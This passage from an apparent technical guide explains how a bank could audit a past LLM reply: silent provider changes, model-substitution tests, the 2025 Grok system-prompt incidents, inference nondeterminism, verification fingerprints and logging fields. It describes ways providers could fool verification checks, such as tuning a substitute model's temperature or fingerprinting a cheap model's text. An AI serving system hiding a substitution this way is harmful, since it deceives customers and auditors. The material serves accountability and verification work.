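Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Published weights can't change, but the company serving them can alter the weights it loads or the software around them. The figure also partly reflects the sample, since most of the endpoints served open-weight models. It is more informative that the researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, they would have found about six, so this is reasonable evidence that OpenAI made no large changes there. That evidence covers only OpenAI's own service, and one of the suspected changes on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, affected OpenAI's GPT-4o.

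Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 changes. In June and July 2025 Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. On one Chutes endpoint the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably means a superficial change to the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Two other changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the total may count the same event twice.

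The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It works only where a provider returns log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. It would also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. The study is good evidence that endpoints change without notice, but much weaker evidence about how often any particular provider changes its endpoints.

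### Many responses can expose a substitute, but one cannot

A customer may suspect that the provider answers some requests with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies call this partial substitution "invisible in any single response". Their test uses only text from the provider, not log probabilities, but the auditor also needs the weights of the model the provider claims to serve.

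The auditor runs that copy over each response and calculates how surprising the text is for the claimed model:

`z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)`

For each token, s_t is the surprise (its negative log probability), H_t is the expected surprise under the model at that point, and σ_t² is the variance. A response written by the claimed model should score near zero, while another model's response may score much higher because it may contain words to which the claimed model assigns low probability.

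Honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without documenting them. These choices tend to move all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the whole batch closest to zero, and then counts the responses that still score above 3. Because honest providers produce a few of these too, the test flags a batch of 200 only when it contains more than five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the replies. One very odd response is therefore not enough to show that a provider is dishonest.

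Mei and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Across audits of the 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, they simulated cheating by mixing real replies from substitute models into replies from the claimed one, so the results are not evidence that any provider cheated. When one reply in ten came from the previous release of Qwen, they detected the substitution in 33% of trials with 200 short replies and 62% with 400. With longer replies, the rates were 69% and 93%. Models from a different family were much easier to detect.

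When the same older Qwen model ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long replies, the test detected it in at most 7% of trials, even when it had written a quarter of the replies. A positive result can also mislead. One endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

If the bank ran either test by sending new requests in December, it would learn only about December's service. If it used an open-weight model and had kept its March prompts and replies, it could in principle score those, but it would first have to check the false-alarm rate on its own kind of traffic. Even a clear result would mean only that some of the March replies probably came from another model, and the bank still could not say whether the customer's reply was one of them.

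### The altered Grok prompts

A company can lose track of the instructions it gives a model, as well as of its provider's servers. xAI lost track of its instructions three times in 2025 for the version of Grok it runs on the social network X.

In February, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let users view the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

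At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made a change to Grok's prompt that xAI called unauthorised. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) covers the result. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

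Less than two months later, the published prompts misled Willison, a careful reader. Late on 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system restored a set of old instructions, and the update stayed live for 16 hours, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". On 10 July, Willison read the prompt on GitHub and picked out the lines he thought were most likely responsible, including an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

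Two days later the Grok account published its own findings. After experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, xAI blamed different lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating its GitHub copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

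The diagnosis is xAI's own, and outsiders can't repeat its experiments on the system as it was that night. xAI's private files may well have contained the offending lines, but the company considered those lines out of use, so an engineer reading the files could have ruled them out. A saved copy of the rendered prompt behind one bad reply would have shown that the prompt included them.

### What version control does prove

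Engineers have a good reply to much of this. A disciplined team keeps its prompts and settings under version control, which records the date and author of every change. It then builds the application into an immutable deployment, a sealed package that nobody can edit while it runs, so any change needs a new package with a new hash. If the bank's deployment log shows that one package ran on every server from 14 January to 10 April, there is no doubt about which configuration was in place on 3 March. These controls would also have made an unauthorised edit like the one in May much harder to make, or at least easy to trace.

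The bank should work this way. The package and its log are strong evidence of the template, the application's code and the settings the bank chose. Together with the approval records, they can also show who had approved the configuration and whether anyone had changed it since, which is one of the bank's ten questions. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can also seal the weights and the serving software into the package.

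The package has a blank for the customer's income but not the figure that filled it. It includes the rule for using the fallback model but doesn't record whether the main model was slow at 14:12. When another company hosts the model, the package leaves out even more.

| What shaped the reply | Evidence if the bank runs the model | Evidence if another company hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Template and chosen settings | The package and deployment log | The same |
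| The customer's figures and the policy passages | A record of the call | The same |
| Model weights | A hash in the package | The provider's statement of which model it used |
| Serving software and hardware | The package and the bank's server records | The provider's internal records |
| Defaults for settings left out | The serving software's code | The provider's documentation, if it covers them |
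| Routing between models and servers | The bank's own routing log | The bank's log for its own fallback, the provider's records for the rest |

With a hosted model, the bank can be more certain of what ran if it requests a fixed snapshot, sets every parameter the provider allows, and saves the model name returned with each response. That name is better evidence than the configuration file because it is recorded at the time of the call. The bank could use it to detect a switch to another model if the provider reports the name honestly, but probably could not have used it to detect Anthropic's routing fault, which sent requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers.

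For the rest, the bank depends on what the provider kept and is willing to disclose. Before signing a contract, when it has more leverage than after a complaint, the bank can ask for notice of changes and access to the provider's records of the bank's requests. Without such terms, it may get the same answer in December that Lambda and Nebius gave the researchers.

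## Why running the call again does not recover the output

Suppose the provider confirms which snapshot answered the customer on 3 March. The bank's engineers could then send the same rendered prompt to that snapshot with the same settings, but they would often get a different reply. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding in the provider's arithmetic and remains even when the engineers turn the random draws off.

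### Random draws and what a seed fixes

Under the formula that turns tokens' scores into probabilities, known as softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores, z, and the temperature, T:

`p(i) / p(j) = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)`

In the earlier example, "suitable" was twice as likely as "probably" at a temperature of 1. At the bank's setting of 0.2, it is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely, and its probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.97. Even then, if the reply contained twenty choices like this one, two runs would match on all twenty only about 30% of the time.

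The next token can also determine which action an agent takes. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent running at a temperature of 1. It looks up the order with a probability of 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and refuses the request with 0.019. More than a third of runs would therefore start with something other than the lookup. Each action returns different information, so the runs can soon have little in common.

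The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates each number from its current state. A seed sets the starting state. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks "suitable" if it is below 0.6, "probably" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "unsuitable" otherwise. A draw of 0.5995 gives "suitable", and the same seed will produce 0.5995 again. Hydari and Iqbal prove that two copies of a model with the same weights, context, decoding software and generator state must write the same text if the calculation gives exactly the same probabilities each time.

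A seed does not fix those probabilities. If rounding lowers the probability of "suitable" to 0.599, the same draw of 0.5995 selects "probably". A seed also does not fix the model, the policy document or the interest rate that a tool returns. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial providers accept a seed but promise only their best effort at repeatable output. Developers are also losing some older controls. According to *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a Google documentation page cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Google's models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k from that release onward.

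### How other customers' requests change the arithmetic

Engineers who want repeatable output usually set the temperature to zero. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so at zero the software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw.

The scores themselves can still vary, because computers round. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 up to 1010. A model's scores come from a great many such additions, so changing their order can change the scores slightly.

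Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published in September 2025, rejects a common explanation for why a language model's output varies between identical calls. The explanation is that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, does many calculations at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order. In He's test, one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

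He traces the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole sum. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel (the low-level program that does the calculation) may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The server would give the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but the bank controls only its own request and cannot see the others.

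Changing the batch size changes a model's top token only where two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the two highest scores had been within 0.05 of each other. If every token in a 500-token reply had this chance of changing, independently of the others, about 61% of replies would contain at least one changed token. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

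Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated each configuration 50 times with four models on four types of GPU. Token probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The softmax formula explains why: a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ/T, where T is the temperature. The same δ therefore changes a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as much as one of 0.99.

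A few matching test runs are weak evidence that a service is repeatable. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens. When they shortened the texts to 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps.

### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but the model then had two different texts to continue.

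Suppose that a complaint concerned one of the eight. If each replay had an independent 0.8% chance of taking the same branch, the chance of seeing that branch at least once in n replays would be:

`1 − 0.992^n`

The engineers would need 373 replays to have a 95% chance of finding the branch, and finding it would not necessarily give them the full text. They would need 37 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing even the most common full text.

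These figures may be too optimistic, because replays on the same server are not independent. If the engineers ran all 373 on a quiet night, the batches might all be small and the rare branch might never appear. Even if the right reply appeared, the engineers could recognise it only if someone had saved it in March, and then they wouldn't need to recover it. Without a saved copy, they would almost certainly get one of the 992 and could easily mistake it for what the customer read.

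### Different chips and longer reasoning

A replay in December may also run on different hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of which write a long reasoning trace before answering.

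DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, was the least stable. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long traces, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. The length comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

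A long trace has many more points at which two words can be nearly tied. At one such point, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. A bank that reran the mortgage question to find out how the model reasoned in March could therefore get a different trace, even if the final advice were the same.

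Whether a rerun gives the same output depends heavily on how precisely the computer stores numbers. BF16, a common format for running models, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while FP32 keeps about seven. On MATH500, another mathematics test, over 90% of the same reasoning model's answers diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, Fu and colleagues found more with large ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost the same amount with batches of 2 and 64. Even if the provider told the bank how busy its server was at 14:12 on 3 March, nobody could use that to work out how likely the reply was to change.

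### Deterministic serving in 2026

Engineers can now remove most of this numerical variation, but doing so slows generation. Horace He rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, so that they add the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one GPU wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 after one kernel was improved.

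Later systems are designed to avoid slowing down every step. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens normally, then recalculates them in short windows using a fixed procedure. It releases them to the user only if the two results match, and otherwise goes back and corrects them. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the steps where the top two tokens are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to give their top token a wider margin, which made changes rarer but did not eliminate them.

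| Method | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | One text from 1,000 runs | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| All calculations in FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.2% of MATH500 answers diverged | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | Under 3.4% diverged | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
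| Rechecking near-ties (*MarginGate*) | Identical greedy output on two models | Rechecks 15% to 19% of steps |
| Training for wider margins (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | 38.1% of replies diverged, down from 53.8% | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

The results come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All the models are open-weight, and *MarginGate* covers only greedy decoding. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same output only on the same hardware and software.

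The main limitation for the bank is that deterministic serving helps with the complaint only if it was already running on 3 March. Switching it on in December makes December's replies consistent with each other, but does not make them match the reply the customer read. With a hosted model, only the provider can switch it on.

### Scoring the recorded reply

If the bank runs an open-weight model itself and saved the prompt and reply, it can feed the recorded tokens back through the model and check whether the model gives them the expected probabilities. This works better than generating a new reply because the model predicts each token from the recorded ones before it. Even if the model would now choose a different 103rd token, it still receives the recorded one when predicting the 104th. The check is also much faster, because the model can process all the positions at once.

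If the record includes log probabilities from March, the engineers can compare them with the new ones directly. If it includes the seed, they can also check the random draws. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this for a common sampling method that adds a random number g, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score ℓ and picks the largest total. The seed lets the checker recreate every g, find the token v that the model should have picked, and compare it with the recorded token r:

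`δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_r + T·g_r)`

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the totals are −0.31 for "suitable", −0.40 for "probably" and −2.20 for "unsuitable". The checker expects "suitable". If the record has "probably", δ is only 0.09, which rounding might explain. If it has "unsuitable", δ is 1.89, which suggests a different model, setting or seed.

In tests on three open-weight models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides followed the same specification. The researchers evaluated the method mainly at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. It could tell a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's short-term memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled results from different GPUs for one of the models, the basic version of the test could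 not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

A single reply to a mortgage customer could therefore be long enough to expose a heavily compressed model, but probably not a small change in settings. Without the seed, a checker must rely on how surprising the tokens are overall. This method needs five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, and Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model.

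### Fingerprints and proofs made during the call

A provider can make later checks more sensitive by saving some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates before its scores. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the final layer for every 32 new tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so a 512-token reply needs about 4 kilobytes. Making the fingerprints adds 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking takes 81 milliseconds in the paper's test.

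To check a fingerprint, someone with the weights runs the recorded text through the model and compares the activations, allowing for small differences. TOPLOC made no errors in its designers' tests, which included different GPUs, substituted models and hidden instructions such as one to praise tacos, but most of the changes it had to detect were large. Its designers say that small edits to a prompt are much harder to detect, and Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed threshold misses minor changes such as quantisation. *DiFR* has its own fingerprint, which detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and used 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

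Both kinds of fingerprint show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, run it once through the expensive one and save valid fingerprints. Checking the random draws against a seed mostly fixes this. Even without that check, TOPLOC is fast enough for real use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model on computers belonging to many different people, used TOPLOC to check contributors' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The project could check batches at random, so contributors did not know which ones it would examine.

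A bank that rents a closed model can't make any of these comparisons itself because it doesn't have the weights. In principle, the provider could use cryptography to prove what it ran without revealing the weights, but this has been too slow to be practical. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it.

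More recent proposals accept small numerical differences instead of requiring an exact calculation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run departs from an idealised full-precision run, assuming that honest rounding errors follow a predictable pattern and that deviations caused by a substituted model do not. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to produce proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer, covering closed weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning. If it works at a reasonable cost, a customer could check a saved reply without trusting the provider. But the provider would have to commit to its configuration beforehand, so the method would not help with earlier calls, such as one from last March.

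### Retired models

All of these checks require the model to still be available. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service on 19 February 2026, after which requests for that snapshot would fail. A bank that had used it to answer a customer on 3 February would have had 16 days to replay the call, and most complaints take longer than that to arrive.

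The bank could send the saved prompt to a newer Claude model, but the reply would show only how the newer model responds. Anthropic could score the old reply if it had kept the weights and the software to run them, but a customer cannot do this and would need the company's agreement. With an open-weight model, the bank can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the weights, tokeniser and serving software, and hardware that can run them.

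## Recording a model call field by field

A bank that saves the prompt and the reply during a model call does not have to replay the call to recover them. The inference record is everything the bank stores about one call at the time it runs. The table lists the fields the record must include when another company hosts the model. The third column gives an estimate of what the bank's engineers could still find in December if nobody had saved the field in March.

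| Field | Where it comes from | Could the bank find it later? | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name requested | The application's request | Usually, unless a flag or fallback changed it | Did the bank ask for a fixed snapshot or an alias? |
| Model name returned | The provider's response | Only from the provider | Which snapshot does the provider report using? |
| Provider and endpoint | The application or gateway | Partly, from network logs | Which company's servers handled her data? |
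| Response identifier | The provider's response | No | Which entry in the provider's own logs is this call? |
| Backend fingerprint | The provider's response, if it includes one | No | Did the serving set-up change between two calls? |
| Sampling parameters | The request | Only those the configuration fixes | How far could chance have changed the wording? |
| Rendered prompt | The request, just before it leaves | Not reliably | What did the model receive about her? |
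| Tool definitions | The request | Often, from the code for that version | Which tools could the model have used? |
| Output | The provider's response | No | What did the model write? |
| Displayed text | The application, after any filters | Only if the customer kept a copy | What did she read? |
| Finish reason | The provider's response | No | Did the reply end naturally or hit a limit? |
| Token counts | The provider's response | Roughly, by counting again | Did the provider process text that the bank did not save? |
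| Start and end times | The application's clock | Roughly, from the web log | Which policy, interest rate and deployment were in force? |
| User and conversation | The customer's login session | Sometimes | Whose call was it, and what came before it? |
| Application version and flags | The deployed package and the flag service | The version, but often not the flags | Which code built the prompt, and who had approved it? |

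Retrieved passages, tool results and reasoning text also belong in the record, and the next two sections cover them.

### Which model answered

In March the bank's application requested "lender-chat-latest". If the response contained a different name, such as "lender-chat-2026-02-20", that was probably the snapshot behind the alias. By saving both names, the bank can show that it used an alias and which snapshot the alias pointed to that day. Some services may repeat the alias in the response. The bank should check before launch whether its provider does this, because if so, it will have to ask the provider for the snapshot's name while the provider still has its logs.

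The recorded provider name can be wrong. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so developers often call their models through OpenAI's programming library, and a logging tool attached to that library may record the provider as OpenAI. OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, publishes conventions for naming the fields in its records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that the recorded provider "may differ from the actual model provider" and suggests also checking the model names and the server address.

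The response identifier is a string that the provider assigns to each response. The bank can't learn anything about the reply from it, but the provider's staff can search for it. During Anthropic's routing faults in 2025, for example, a customer who had saved identifiers could at least have asked about particular requests. OpenAI also lets callers attach up to 16 labelled values of their own to a request. If the bank includes its own call identifier among them, both companies can match their records.

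Some responses include a backend fingerprint. *Class ChatCompletion*, a page of OpenAI's Java documentation, describes this as a string representing the backend configuration that the model runs with. If two calls have the same prompt, snapshot and seed but different fingerprints, a change in the serving set-up may explain why the replies differ. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what changed, and a matching fingerprint can rule out only what the provider counts as a change. The Java library treats the field as optional, so the bank's code should write "not returned" when it is missing.

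OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* adds two fields for the service tier. One holds the tier the application requested, which can be "auto", and the other holds the tier OpenAI chose during the call.

### Settings that the request left out

For every sampling parameter, the record should contain either the value the application sent or a note that it sent none. The bank's configuration sets the temperature to 0.2 and does not set top-p, so its record should read "temperature: 0.2" and "top-p: not sent". Entering the provider's documented default for top-p would be a mistake, because defaults change and an investigator in December would take an engineer's guess for an observation.

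The note matters because a blank could mean either that the application didn't send the parameter or that the logging tool didn't save it. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't distinguish these cases for top-p, because they have a field for its value but none for recording that the request omitted it.

The bank should save the settings with each call, even if they rarely change. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that parameter support can differ between models, so a setting that works on the bank's main model may not work on its fallback. The sampling parameters take up perhaps a hundred bytes, so keeping them all is easier than deciding which to drop. For bulky data, it is sensible to follow Ojewale and colleagues, who argue that an audit trail need not preserve "every low-level knob", only enough to tell whether a change in configuration could explain a change in outcomes.

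Log probabilities take up more space, and OpenAI returns them only on request. They would show how close the model came to writing "unsuitable" instead of "suitable", and nobody can obtain the original values from a hosted model afterwards. A bank could reasonably request them for loan assessments and skip them for questions about a branch's opening hours.

### The prompt, the tools and the reply

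The application should save the rendered prompt after the last code that can change it has run. Applications often drop old messages from a long conversation or add safety instructions just before sending the prompt. If the logging code runs before these steps, it saves text that the model never received. Logging tools can cause the same problem by shortening long messages, which OpenTelemetry allows, so the record should show whether a tool has done this.

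With a hosted model, the bank can save the prompt as it sends it, but usually not the exact input the model receives. The provider's software joins the messages and tool definitions into a single sequence of tokens, sometimes adds instructions of its own, and doesn't normally return the result.

The token counts are a partial check on what happened next. If the mortgage prompt normally comes to about 2,900 tokens and the provider one day reports 3,300 for a prompt of the same length, the provider has probably added text or changed its tokeniser. The check works only if the count covers the whole input. Providers often cache the start of a prompt, reusing earlier work on the same text, and OpenTelemetry asks logging tools to include these cached tokens in the total.

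A tool definition gives the tool's name, describes what it does and lists the values it accepts. The model chooses tools using these descriptions, so their wording can affect an answer. If the bank's definition described the result as "the current rate" but the tool returned only the advertised rate, the model would have had no indication that this customer would pay more. Without the definitions, an investigator also can't tell whether the model had a useful tool and didn't use it, or never had it.

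The bank needs to record the reply both as the provider returned it and as the user saw it. The application may have added a disclaimer or replaced a reply that a filter rejected. If it asked the model for several candidate replies, it also had to pick one. OpenTelemetry has a field for the messages a model returns but none for the text the user sees, so the bank has to define that field itself.

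The finish reason records why the text ended. The value "stop" normally means the model finished, and "length" means it reached a token limit. If the limit cut off the words "provided that your overtime continues", a customer might read only "This loan is suitable for you". In OpenAI's interface, the limit covers reasoning tokens as well as visible ones, so a model that reasons at length may reach it after producing little visible text.

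Streaming creates another gap between what the model wrote and what the customer read. Many applications display a reply word by word as it arrives. If the customer closes the page halfway through, the provider may still finish the reply and count every token, so the application should save how much text it had displayed when the connection ended.

### Time, user and application version

The bank needs precise times, in a single time zone, to match a call to the policy, interest rate and deployment in force when it was made. OpenAI's response includes a creation time in whole seconds. If that time differs from the bank's clock by more than a few seconds, one of the clocks is probably wrong, and anyone putting events in order should know that.

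An internal account number is enough to identify the user. The record also needs a conversation identifier, because the customer's question at 14:12 may depend on something she wrote at 14:05. If a staff member used the system on her behalf, the record should identify both people.

The best record of the application's version is the hash of the deployed package, together with the setting of each feature flag for the call. A deployment identifier links the call to the bank's approvals. Ojewale and colleagues include a deployment identifier in the short list of fields shared by every event in their audit trail, including changes of settings and committee approvals. Their list has no separate fields for prompts, outputs or sampling parameters, so these would go into an open-ended field for details. A company that adopts the list would have to specify what that field contains for model calls.

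### Hashing the prompt in two places

A hash lets the bank check whether two texts are identical without comparing them word by word. For prompts, the bank needs one hash of the template, with its blanks still empty, and another of the rendered prompt. Two lines from the bank's template and the matching lines of the prompt on 3 March might look like this:

```
Template:  Today is {date}.
           The customer earns {income} a year and owes {debts}.

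Rendered:  Today is 3 March 2026.
           The customer earns €42,000 a year and owes €9,500.
```

The bank can produce and use the hashes in five steps.

1. Fix the byte form. A hash function works on bytes, and the same visible text can correspond to different bytes. The euro sign takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, but one byte in an older Windows encoding. Windows and Linux also mark the end of a line differently. The bank should choose one form, write the choice down and make the application send exactly the bytes that it hashes.
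2. Hash the template and call the result H1. This can happen once, when the bank builds the package.
3. Fill in the blanks, add the customer's message and the retrieved text, and hash the complete rendered prompt.
4. Save each text in a store that uses the hash as the text's address. If the store already has a text at H1, the application doesn't save it again, so thousands of calls can share one copy of the template.
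5. Write both hashes into the record of the call, along with the values that filled the blanks.

Structured data needs extra care in the first step. Applications usually send messages as JSON, a text format in which the order of the labelled fields has no meaning, so a database may return the fields in a different order. The hash would then no longer match, even though nobody had changed the content. It is safest to save the original bytes rather than rebuild them later.

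Suppose the customer had sent the same message a day earlier, with the same figures, policy passages and interest rate. The rendered prompt would differ only in the date. The table compares that call with the real one, and with a call made after the bank edited the template in April.

| Call | Hash of the template | Hash of the rendered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | H1 | H2 |
| 3 March | H1 | H3 |
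| 13 April, after the edit | H4 | H5 |

The template hash stays the same until someone edits the template. The rendered hash changes every day because the prompt includes the date, and in practice it changes more often because each customer has different figures. An engineer who had only the rendered hash could not tell an unauthorised edit from a new date or a different customer's figures. The template hash is therefore the one to watch for unexpected changes, and the rendered hash identifies what a particular call sent.

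The bank can also use the two hashes to check for prompt text that didn't come from the template or the saved values. An engineer fills in the template stored at H1 with the saved values, adds the saved message and documents, and hashes the result. If the new hash doesn't match H3, some other part of the software changed the prompt. This check could have exposed the old instructions that returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025.

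All of this depends on keeping the text. If the bank kept only H3, it could confirm that a prompt found elsewhere matched, but the match would not explain why the model called the loan suitable.

Ojewale and colleagues published sample software that records hashes of each request to a web service and each response, with an optional short preview of the text. In their design, these entries point to fuller logs that fewer people can open. A company that installed the sample software without building the fuller logs would have only the hashes and any previews.

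A bare hash can also reveal the customer's figures, because someone who knew the rest of the prompt could hash every likely combination of income and debt until one matched. With incomes in steps of €500 up to €200,000 and debts in the same steps up to €100,000, there are about 80,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. The bank should therefore protect hashes of personal data almost as carefully as the data itself.

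### What OpenTelemetry records by default

A company that already uses OpenTelemetry may assume that it has an inference record. OpenTelemetry's software writes a span for each operation, which is an entry with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The conventions give every field a requirement level. In the copy of April 2026, the levels for a model call were these:

| Level | When a logging tool records the field | Fields |
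|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | Type of operation, provider name |
| Conditionally required | When a stated condition holds | Model name requested, seed, conversation identifier, type of error |
| Recommended | Normally, though it may leave the field out | Model name returned, response identifier, temperature, top-p, finish reason, token counts, server address |
| Opt-in | Only if the company switches it on | Messages sent, messages returned, system instructions, tool definitions |

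Tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents have their own spans and are also opt-in. The backend fingerprint is recommended for calls to OpenAI.

A logging tool can therefore follow the conventions and still omit both the returned model name and every word of the exchange. With a default installation, the bank would know in December that it had made a chat call to "lender-chat-latest", and probably how many tokens the call used. That would be enough to check the provider's bill but not to answer the customer. The conventions do require a tool to record the seed whenever the request includes one, which is odd because a seed is useless for checking a reply without the prompt.

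OpenTelemetry's default setting is "Don't record instructions, inputs, or outputs," because prompts are often large and sensitive, storing them costs money, and the engineers who read monitoring data may have no right to read customers' messages. Storage cost is a weak reason for a bank. A prompt of 2,900 tokens is about 12 kilobytes, so 50,000 such calls a day would fill about 220 gigabytes a year before compression. Privacy is a much better reason, because many people in a company can usually open its monitoring system.

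The project's solution for live systems is to store the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and put only a reference on the span. This suits the hashing scheme because the bank can use H3 as the reference. The April copy did not yet define a common format for these references, and its section on streaming still contained only a heading.

Monitoring systems often save only a fraction of their spans to reduce costs. Engineers call this sampling, but it is unrelated to the sampling a model uses to choose tokens. If the bank saved one span in ten, the call of 3 March would have a 90% chance of being missing. OpenTelemetry allows for this, so a logging tool that lets a company add its own upload code should run that code on every call, including calls whose spans it discards. The upload code may also alter the text, for example by removing account numbers, and the saved prompt then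 differs from what the model received.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event that can store inputs, outputs and parameters independently of the spans. The event is also opt-in, and not every programming language supports it yet.

The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, semantic-conventions-genai, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. The old page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that the project no longer maintains the conventions there. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June and reports that the new repository still lists the conventions as "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. It also reports that recording content remains opt-in. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells software for managing model calls.

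OpenTelemetry's old field list, *Gen AI*, marks every current field as moved. It includes a few fields that were not in the April table for model calls, such as a reasoning token count, a streaming marker and a prompt name. The prompt name is less useful than a hash, because the recorded name would stay the same if someone edited `mortgage_v12.txt` without renaming it.

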